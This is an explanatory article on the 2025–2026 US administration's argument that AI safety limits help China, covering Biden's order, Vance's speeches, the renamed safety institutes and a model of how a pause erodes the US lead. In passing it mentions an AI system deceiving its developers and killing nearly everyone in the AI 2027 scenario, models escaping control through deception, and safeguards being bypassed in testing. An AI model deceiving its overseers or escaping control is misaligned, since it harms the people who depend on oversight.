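# The 2025 US administration's argument that AI safety restraint helps China

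## The dispute and the people in it

People had argued for years about whether the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems should slow down or accept outside checks, because those systems might one day do great harm. After US President Donald Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025, the officials he put in charge of AI policy opposed most such limits, often citing China as the reason.

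The administration argues that the United States and China are in a race for AI, and that the winner will set the world's standards and collect the economic and security benefits. In its view, rules or pauses that slow American companies let China take the lead because they do not slow Chinese ones. It says the people who ask for such limits are either alarmists or companies that want rules to protect them from competitors.

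The administration opens its AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, with the claim that the country is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". This is race framing, which describes AI development as a contest between nations that one of them will win. The China objection is the more specific argument that if the United States holds back, China will not, and will take the lead. "Doomer" is a dismissive label for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe or human extinction.

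Three terms from law and economics also recur. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry or company shapes rules for its own benefit, often to shut out competitors. Preemption occurs when the federal government uses its authority to override or block state laws. Export controls are US rules that require a licence to sell certain technology, such as advanced AI chips, abroad. They differ from the other restrictions in this dispute because they slow China and not American developers. China hawks, who favour a confrontational US policy toward China, have mostly wanted strict export controls.

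### From safety tests to a ban

Restraint means any deliberate limit on AI development for safety's sake, and these limits differ enormously in how much they would burden a company. The mildest require a developer to test its frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) for dangerous abilities, or to tell the government or the public what it found, while training continues. A pause goes much further, temporarily stopping or slowing the training of more capable AI systems in one country or several. A prohibition goes further still, banning the building of superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks) until stated conditions hold.

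The best-known demand for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about threats to human existence. In 2025 the institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported building it.

Most safety proposals of 2025 did not call for a pause or a ban. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in June. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring advanced models to go through a federal testing programme before release.

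Trump himself later adopted one of the milder measures. On 2 June 2026 he signed Executive Order 14409, which encourages developers to give the federal government 30 days of access to their most advanced models before public release. According to Defense One (2026), an earlier outline had asked for 90 days, and the final version also forbids agencies to impose licensing. On 21 May Trump had refused to sign a draft. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *Trump signs an executive order that invites vetting of top AI models* quotes him explaining the refusal by saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody". Defense One attributed the draft's collapse to industry complaints about overregulation. The two explanations may both be true, but either way, even a voluntary testing scheme prompted the argument about China.

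How much a limit on AI development matters to the race with China depends on the size of the US lead. *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's chief AI adviser until that March, estimated the lead at six to nine months. On that estimate, a six-month American pause that China ignored would use up most or all of the lead. Thirty days of government testing before release would delay a product by a month at most and would not interrupt training.

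### A letter, a summit and an order

The pause letter appeared on 22 March 2023, eight days after the American company OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and the signers asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules strict enough to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signers said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. They cited OpenAI's own statement that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used for new models, and said that point had come.

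The letter's milder second half got less attention. In it, the signers asked for dedicated AI regulators, tracking of very capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks on AI-made content, audits, legal liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A government could do all of that without stopping anyone from training AI systems.

The institute counts 31,810 signatures. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers. No laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. The condition about "all key actors" was the hard one to meet, because nobody had a way to hold even the American laboratories to a pause, let alone the Chinese ones.

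In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration did not commit them to anything specific, but Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models. More summits followed, including one in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance spoke.

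Two days before Bletchley opened, President Joe Biden had issued the order that Trump would later make his main example of overregulation. In the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence, to direct the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters (numbers adjusted in training) that performed well, or could easily be changed to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. Such tasks included helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, running powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

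Companies had to report on:

- their training activities, current and planned, and how they protected training from sophisticated attackers;
- who held the model's weights, the parameters that determine its outputs, and how the holder guarded them;
- the results of "red-team" tests, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail or misbehave, and what the company had done about the problems.

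Until the Commerce Department set a more precise definition, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a hundred trillion trillion. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was a thousand times lower. Owners of computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations a second had to report their location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need 10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 1,000,000 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model up to the reporting threshold. Biden also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models that could help carry out cyberattacks.

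These reporting duties did not let the government stop a training run or forbid a release. A company with alarming test results had to hand them over and describe its countermeasures. Biden left room for more by asking the Secretary of Homeland Security for recommendations on regulating the training and deployment of models that might help people make weapons of mass destruction. He too wanted the United States to lead, and wrote that the speed of AI progress "compels the United States to lead in this moment". He saw safety rules as part of that leadership.

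### January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order within hours of taking office. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148, which repealed many Biden-era orders at once. Biden's AI order is item (ggg) on the repeal list, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*, an online copy of part of the US Code.

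Three days later Trump replaced it with the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told his science, AI and national security advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order, and told the agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of the new policy. He also gave the advisers 180 days to write an action plan, which they published on 23 July as *Winning the Race*. The January order does not mention China, and it refers to safety only in the title of the Biden order that Trump had just repealed.

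Trump later described the repeal more bluntly. In a December 2025 order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he called it the end of "my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to match to Biden's reporting duties, which applied only above a threshold that hardly any model had crossed by January 2025. It makes more sense as a fear of where the Homeland Security recommendations might have led.

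On the day Trump took office, DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou, China, that had grown out of a hedge fund, released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, R1 came close to o1, then OpenAI's best publicly available model of the same type, and DeepSeek let anyone download it. The release gave Trump's officials the best evidence they would have that the race with China was close. A week later, Nvidia, the American company whose chips most laboratories use, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the most any company had ever lost in one day.

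R1's release was a shock partly because of the low reported cost of training the model it was built on, V3. DeepSeek had estimated that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier experiments and chip purchases. Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

People drew opposite lessons from DeepSeek's progress. Opponents of regulation argued that the American lead was too small to risk losing time to safety rules. Supporters of export controls noted that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market to stay within the American limits, and that Washington had not restricted them until October 2023. American restraint was not the reason DeepSeek had caught up so far, since no American laboratory had paused in 2023 or 2024 and the burden of Biden's order on developers had been paperwork. DeepSeek's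 progress was good evidence that the race was close, but much weaker evidence that safety rules were the reason.

### The officials

Vance, a former venture capital investor and senator for Ohio, has been vice president since 20 January 2025. He first took the administration's argument abroad in Paris. The law firm Mintz's summary, *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*, records that he went to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". In May 2025 an interviewer asked him directly about pausing AI development.

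David Sacks did more than anyone else to turn the argument into daily policy. Trump named him "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Fortune (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent Silicon Valley fundraisers and a close associate of Vance. Sacks, a venture investor, worked as a "special government employee", a status that limited him to 130 days of service, which he spread over more than a year. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that an administration official confirmed on 26 March 2026 that he had left the post. He went on to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, whose members include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Months later, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

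The other three worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Michael Kratsios, its director, had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him 74 to 25 on 25 March 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025), he saw staying ahead of China in technologies such as AI as a national security imperative. He was still in office in June 2026, when IANS's *AI must be demystified, says White House official* (2026) covered one of his speeches.

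Sriram Krishnan, who began his career at Microsoft, was senior policy adviser for AI. Trump announced his appointment on 22 December 2024 and paired him with Sacks to shape and coordinate AI policy (Axios, 2024). On 6 June 2026 Krishnan said he would leave at the end of the month but gave no reason (South China Morning Post, *Trump AI policy adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave position*, 2026).

Dean Ball had the shortest stay. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, he joined as a senior policy adviser in mid-April 2025 and announced his departure on 11 August, less than three weeks after the action plan came out. He returned to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In *Dean Ball to join FAI as Senior Fellow* (2025), the foundation credited him with a key role in drafting the plan.

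After Sacks and Krishnan left, Trump put someone from outside this group in charge of coordinating federal AI policy. On 4 October 2026 he named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a new task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. The name can mislead because Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as Fortune reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

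## The Vice President's Paris speech, February 2025

Vance made the administration's case abroad on 11 February 2025, two weeks after the release of DeepSeek's R1 set off Nvidia's record fall. He spoke at the AI Action Summit, which France and India co-chaired at the Grand Palais in Paris. The earlier summits, at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024, had concentrated on the harm AI might do. France wanted this one to attract investment, and Euronews (2025) reported that the hosts had made clear they were "open for business". His speech lasted about fifteen minutes, and he left before President Emmanuel Macron closed the meeting.

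### The speech from start to finish

Vance (2025), in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, opened by setting aside AI safety, the subject of the earlier summits. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", and that AI safety was the title of a conference "a couple of years ago". He thought that officials who meet to discuss a new technology are often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Restricting it now, he said, would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations. He raised this concern about regulatory capture in the first two minutes, long before he discussed hostile governments.

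He then listed four priorities:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States would be the partner that foreign countries and businesses chose.
- The administration would encourage growth, because "excessive regulation" could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
- American AI would stay free of ideological bias, and nobody would turn it into a tool for "authoritarian censorship".
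- AI would create jobs in the United States and make workers more productive without replacing them.

None of Vance's four points addresses the dangers that governments had met to discuss at Bletchley Park. The first comes closest to framing AI as a race, but Vance was talking about winning customers and partners.

Vance said that the United States led the world in AI and that the administration planned to keep that lead by ensuring that companies built the most powerful systems in America with American chips. He attributed the lead to light regulation, which had encouraged companies to experiment and invest. As evidence, he cited a forecast that companies would spend roughly $700 billion on AI in 2028, more than half of it in the United States. The forecast may well be right, but it does not show that light regulation caused the lead. America also had the leading chip designers, the largest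 cloud companies and the deepest capital markets, and its AI boom had continued during the nearly fifteen months that Biden's order was in force.

Vance invited other countries to follow the American model, but said the administration was "troubled" by reports that some governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, and that it would not accept such measures. He gave two European Union laws as examples. He said the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms, had produced massive rules about taking down content and policing "so-called misinformation". He also said the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, meant endless legal costs for small firms, and that some had blocked European users to avoid it.

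Neither law has much to do with the safety of frontier models. The EU's AI Act does, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Vance did not mention it, and those duties did not begin until August 2025. His examples support the claim that broad rules can hurt small companies, but they are much weaker evidence against safety tests for a handful of very large developers, which is what most proposals for restraint involved.

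Vance next said that AI needed reliable power and good chips, but that many allied countries were losing their industry and driving reliable power off their grids. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said. Countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He was now describing AI as a race, but he did not say whom the United States was racing.

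Vance compared AI to the steam engine and said that this new industrial revolution would never happen if overregulation deterred innovators from taking risks. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often "the people who already have an incumbent advantage". When a "massive incumbent" asked for safety rules, he argued, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company, but that October Sacks made the same accusation against Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models.

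Vance next mocked American image generators that had drawn George Washington as a black man, and promised that American AI systems would never restrict free speech. He then said "hostile foreign adversaries" had used AI to rewrite history, watch people and censor them. He said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and spread propaganda abroad. The administration, he said, would block such efforts, protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse, and work with allies to cut adversaries off from dangerous capabilities.

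Vance also warned the other governments at the summit about buying from authoritarian regimes. He said everyone knew the cheap, subsidised equipment that such countries exported, "from CCTV to 5G", and that working with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". If a deal looked too good, he said, they should remember the Silicon Valley saying that people who are not paying for a product are the product. The saying fits DeepSeek's R1 as well as it fits cameras and phone masts, because DeepSeek had just made R1 free to download worldwide. Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, made the same connection for the German broadcaster DW, and noted that Vance appeared to mean the government in Beijing but never named it.

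Vance promised workers training and a say in policy, then closed by describing the sword of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought for the Americans in their revolution. He had held the sword the day before. It was on display at Les Invalides, according to London Business School. He said it made him think of weapons that are "dangerous in the wrong hands" but serve liberty and prosperity in the right ones. People might consider AI dangerous too, he said, but if the countries present chose "to hold ourselves back", they would change not only their GDP or stock markets but also the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun.

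He then made his one concession, that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". But "focus matters", he said, and it now had to be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns he meant or who should deal with them.

### Where China comes in

The word "China" does not occur in the speech. When Vance talked about regulation, the losses he described were mostly economic: companies that never start, power plants that nobody builds, and an industrial revolution that does not arrive. In a separate passage on authoritarian governments, he described the dangers of theft, surveillance and dependence on their equipment, and his remedies were to guard American technology and warn allies against the alternatives. The China objection connects the two passages by claiming that rules at home would let those governments take the lead. Vance did not make that claim in either passage.

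The Lafayette story comes closest to making this argument. If AI is like the sword, someone will wield it, and free countries that hold back may leave it to the wrong people. But even there, Vance described only what free countries would lose, without saying who would gain. The speech came so soon after DeepSeek's release that his audience could easily infer that China would, and he probably expected them to.

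The missing step matters because the two passages support different policies. A government that accepted everything Vance said about authoritarian regimes could tighten export controls and still make its own developers test their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took almost exactly that position in the company's statement on the summit. His first demand was that democracies lead in AI and stop authoritarian countries from using it to gain military dominance, and he wanted much more attention to the supply of chips and chip-making equipment.

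Amodei's second demand was more work on the risks of the technology itself, from help with biological weapons to systems that act beyond human control. Companies had already promised to publish and follow safety plans. He wanted governments to enforce the transparency of those plans and to help measure the dangers, with outside evaluators taking part. He thought time was short because AI systems might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly would by 2030. He called the summit as a whole a "missed opportunity" and did not mention Vance.

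Amodei and Vance agreed that authoritarian countries must not win, but disagreed about whether safety measures would help them win. Vance offered no evidence in Paris that they would. Safety plans and tests before release would barely reduce a lead of several months, so his argument is stronger against a pause, which he did not discuss until an interviewer raised it in May. But Amodei had an interest at stake, because he ran a company that Vance's remark about incumbents could describe.

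Amodei and Vance also disagreed about jobs. Amodei warned that AI could bring the largest change to the global labour market in human history. Vance had told the summit that AI would "never replace human beings" and that industry leaders who talked about the fear of replacing workers missed the point.

Supporters of lighter regulation welcomed the speech. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised it the same day as a "full-throated rejection" of cautious European regulation. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, particularly liked its support for "permissionless innovation", the principle that people should be able to try new technology without first getting official approval. The news agency AP's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) described the message to allies less warmly, saying there was room for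 them on the "Trump train" but the United States was willing to leave them behind.

### The declaration that China signed

Like Vance, other leaders in Paris wanted fewer rules. Macron told the summit that he favoured cutting red tape, and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said the EU would reduce bureaucratic hurdles, as Hallam reported. Macron still thought some regulation was necessary, because people would reject AI they could not trust. The hosts had planned a summit about investment well before Vance arrived, so he did not start the move away from safety, although he took it further than anyone else.

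The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) covered only civil uses of AI and set no limits on training or release. The signatories promised to widen access to AI, to make it "open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy", and to avoid market concentration. They also wanted AI to be environmentally sustainable. They commended the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments that companies had made there.

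The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) lists 58 countries as signatories, including the Vatican, plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported 60 countries, which is correct only if the two organisations count as countries. China signed, but the United States and Britain did not, although both had signed the Bletchley declaration fifteen months earlier.

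The American government gave no immediate reason for refusing to sign the declaration, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* mentioned reports that American officials had objected to the wording about "sustainable and inclusive AI". That objection would fit Vance's third priority, which opposed ideological bias, better than it fits any worry about China, since the declaration set no limits that could have slowed an American company.

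Britain's explanation for not signing was nearly the opposite of Vance's argument. A government spokesperson told the BBC that ministers agreed with much of the text but found it too vague on global governance and too weak on the "harder questions" about national security. Britain did sign other summit agreements, on sustainability and cybersecurity. In a letter to a member of the House of Lords that July, the minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons and added that the government still intended to legislate on AI. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told the BBC it was hard to see what in the text the government disagreed with.

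Campaigners for restraint disliked the declaration too. The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it thought the text vague and unambitious. In *France's AI Action Summit*, the Washington think tank CSIS said civil society groups more widely were disappointed that leaders preferred to talk about speed and innovation when frontier models had become much more capable since the Bletchley Park summit. CSIS also noted that some of the discussion about losing human control of AI had taken place at side events.

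China's signature is weak evidence about whether it would accept real limits, since signing required nothing of it. It does show that China was still willing to sign a joint text on AI when the United States was not. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter was meant to include "all key actors", which would mean American and Chinese officials negotiating with each other. After Paris, the summits looked like a less promising place to start those negotiations.

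### The renaming of the safety institutes

On 14 February, three days after the speech, Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, and the institute would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's scientists. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start.

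In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that Britain rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists". Vance could have said the same. But Kyle also said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", and that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that danger might come from "the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore it.

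Vance's speech itself probably changed little in London, though the renaming came only three days later and Fortune (2025) set the two side by side. Kyle did not cite Vance in his own speech or his letter, and he is unlikely to have planned a reorganisation involving several departments in that time. When reporters asked about the unsigned declaration, Downing Street insisted that "this isn't about the US". Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* acknowledged the common explanation, that British ministers wanted to avoid tariffs and stay on good terms with Trump, but argued for looking at domestic causes. American influence remains possible, because Trump had made his views on AI regulation clear before the Paris summit.

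The changes in Washington are easier to trace, and they stem more from Trump's January order than from the Paris speech. The American AI Safety Institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Commerce Department. When NIST first recruited outside organisations to a research consortium for the institute, it listed "responsible AI" among the kinds of expertise it wanted. In early March 2025 it sent the members a new cooperative research agreement. According to Biometric Update, NIST told partner scientists to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives in response to the administration's campaign against "ideological bias" in AI. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) likewise traced the pressure on NIST's scientists and partners to Trump's directive.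 Vance had presented the same policy in Paris as his third priority, so the speech and the new agreement had a common origin.

The institute's future was uncertain that winter. It had no place at the Paris summit, and it narrowly escaped deep cuts by the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, as Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on 29 May. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced a different name without the word "safety", the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

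The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) gives the official reason. Lutnick said that people had used "censorship and regulations" for too long "under the guise of national security", and that these would no longer limit innovators. The centre would make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also evaluate adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Its work on adversaries' systems and foreign regulation closely matches Vance's warnings about authoritarian technology and European rules. Lutnick did not mention the speech, so the match is better evidence of a consistent policy than of Vance's personal influence.

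Both institutes kept testing AI systems under their new names. In Chris MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed CAISI as a continuation of the old institute's core mission. A federal taskforce that the institute set up under Biden to test models for national security risks was still expanding in May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The consortium lost "safety" from its name that month, a change that FedScoop linked to a recommendation in the July 2025 action plan. Its new task groups still include one on chemical and biological security and another on the bias and limitations of generative tools.

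## The Vice President's answer on pausing AI, May 2025

In Paris, Vance had left his audience to infer how American restraint might help China. He explained it three months later, in the form of a question, when Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the New York Times, asked him about pausing AI. Douthat interviewed him in Rome on 19 May 2025, and the Times released the recording two days later as a podcast episode, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (Douthat, 2025).

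### The answer in Rome

Douthat and Vance spent most of the hour on immigration, trade and Vance's Catholic faith. Near the end, Douthat mentioned that the new pope was thinking about the Church's response to AI and had taken his name from Leo XIII, who worked out its response to the industrial age. He asked Vance how likely an AI-driven economic revolution was during Trump's term, and how much the downsides worried him.

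Vance was relaxed about jobs. He expected truck drivers, for example, to get more sleep and higher wages. He worried about "pretty much everything non-economic". He feared that teenagers would form relationships with chatbots built to hold their attention and then find other people unsatisfying. He also feared that cybersecurity would disappear, leaving nobody sure that a bank account was safe, and that AI-driven interference in space would cripple communications.

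He added that he had read the paper by Douthat's previous guest, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Douthat had interviewed for *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025). Kokotajlo was the lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April. In it, an American company finds signs that its newest system is deceiving it while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one ending, the Americans race on and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, they slow down and keep control.

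Douthat's last question on AI was close to that choice. He set aside "the ultimate Skynet scenario", a reference to the computer system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. He asked whether the US government could take a pause if AI merely seemed "to be getting out of control in some way", given the arms race with China. Vance replied that he honestly did not know. Part of the problem, he said, was "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", in which case Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI". (The PRC is the People's Republic of China.)

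This answer was more open than his Paris speech had suggested it would be. He did not dispute that AI might get out of control, rule out a pause, or say that China would refuse one. But the only consideration he raised was a reason not to pause, and he described the consequences of pausing in very strong terms.

Vance then changed the subject to the Church. He said the American government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" through the changes AI would bring, but the Church was, and he hoped Pope Leo would see this as one of his tasks. The Church can tell governments what it thinks they owe to people, but it cannot stop a training run in San Francisco or Hangzhou, and Vance did not say who should decide whether to stop one.

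### Vance's remarks in 2026

A year later, Leo took up the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal letter on Church teaching. According to NBC News, as quoted by Political Wire, he urged restraint as an "exercise of responsible care for the human family" that does not stop progress. America Magazine (2026) reported that he also wanted "the most rigorous ethical constraints" on AI in war.

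Vance told NBC on 26 May 2026 that he had read "bits and pieces" of the document and said it sounded "very profound". He added, according to the Catholic news site Zeale, that "if we make it through this successfully", the moral leadership of the Pope and the Church would be a large part of the reason. He did not connect the Pope's call for restraint to anything his government, which was promoting rapid AI development, might do. His most specific comment was that new technology made it necessary to update the Church's doctrine of just war.

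Vance was still uneasy in September about how people use AI. Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026) reported a podcast interview in which he said a burial ceremony for a retired AI model had made him very uncomfortable, and called asking AI for marital advice "kind of satanic". Earlier in the year he had told Air Force Academy graduates that humans, not machines, must make decisions over life and death. None of these remarks concerned the pace of AI development.

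Reporters asked Vance about the pace of AI development on 14 September, after a weekend of calls for a pause. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms' push for regulation* (2026) reported him saying that the administration was concerned but wanted to "regulate smartly". He said the United States was in a "long-term AI race" with the Chinese and had to "stay ahead of the curve". He found it "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name the companies or explain what they might be hiding. He wanted Congress and the White House to agree on any regulation so that it would last.

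His tone hardened after that. On 2 October, *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reported that he had compared the commotion about AI and the attempts to regulate it with governments' response to Covid-19, which many American conservatives regard as the great official overreaction of their lifetimes. On 25 November, he spoke of an "arms race with China" while discussing Nvidia's chips, according to Gooding's (2026) *JD Vance Says Nvidia Will Play Key Role in Controlling Chip Sales*.

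Vance seems to have moved slightly towards opposing a pause. In 2025 he raised the race with China as a reason for doubt. By late 2026 he was treating the race as settled fact, and had added the suspicion of regulatory capture that he had voiced in Paris. But Douthat had asked about a hypothetical emergency, while the reporters were asking about a real demand, which some of the companies Vance distrusted supported. He had also become more willing to discuss federal rules. Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, dismissed the mixture as a "half-skeptical act", useful to a Republican planning for life after Trump. That may be part of it, but Vance had raised the same fears about chatbots and lonely teenagers with Douthat sixteen months earlier.

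### The argument inside the question

Vance's reply in Rome is the shortest version of the China objection that any senior official has given. As an argument against a pause, it needs four premises:

- China would cover the whole American lead while the pause lasted.
- China would not pause if the United States did.
- A Chinese lead would be worse than the danger that a pause reduces.
- The United States would be pausing alone.

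The second and last premises sound alike, but the second predicts what Beijing would do and the last describes what Washington would be doing. If any of the four is false, a pause might still do some harm, but it would not have the result that Vance feared. In *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* (Lindsay), a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, Graylin called the usual reasoning, that "if we slow down, China won't", "complete BS". That dismissal is too quick, because some of the premises are much stronger than others.

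### The lead and the length of a pause

Suppose that the best American laboratories are L months ahead, meaning that Chinese laboratories working at their normal speed would need L months to get to where the Americans are today. The Americans then stop for T months. If the Chinese carry on at r times their normal speed, they make up rT months, and the American lead at the end of the pause is

L − rT

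A negative result means that China has gone ahead. Two cases with illustrative figures show how much depends on the inputs:

- If L = 7, T = 6 and r = 0.5, the remaining lead is 7 − (0.5 × 6) = 4 months.
- If L = 3, T = 6 and r = 1, it is 3 − (1 × 6) = −3, so the Americans come out three months behind.

The pause lasts six months in both cases. The longest pause that still leaves the two countries level is L ÷ r, or fourteen months in the first case and three in the second.

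The formula crudely assumes that American progress stops completely. Laboratories that stopped training larger models could still improve their methods and build data centres, and so lose less ground. The formula also allows r to be greater than 1, which could happen if the pause led investors and researchers to move to China.

There is good reason to expect r to be less than 1, because Chinese laboratories have owed some of their speed to American ones. OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024 showed that step-by-step reasoning worked, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A laboratory that copies a leader knows which methods work and can avoid most dead ends, but if the leader stops, it has to find the next step itself.

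But this effect would come late, because Chinese laboratories could still learn from every American model released before the pause. They might progress at nearly full speed until they had almost caught up. In the first example above, r might be close to 1 for most of the six months, leaving a lead nearer to one month than four. Dependence on American models is therefore a better reason to doubt that China would overtake the United States during a pause than to doubt that it would catch up.

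The other input is the size of the lead, and the published estimates measure different things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best model with freely downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, looked only at cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

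Vance gave a longer estimate of the US lead in a radio interview with the conservative host Glenn Beck. According to Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*, he thought the United States was "probably 12 months, maybe two years ahead" in critical hardware, infrastructure and engineering talent. These are inputs to AI, and a country can be well ahead in them while its rival's models are close behind. The table shows how much of each estimated lead, including Sacks's, would remain after a six-month American pause.

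| Estimate | What it measures | Lead (months) | Left after six months, r = 1 | Left after six months, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General benchmark scores of public models | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity ability of open-weight models | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 | 3 to 4 |
| Sacks, 2026 | His overall judgement | 6 to 9 | 0 to 3 | 3 to 6 |
| Vance, to Beck | Hardware, infrastructure, talent | 12 to 24 | 6 to 18 | 9 to 21 |

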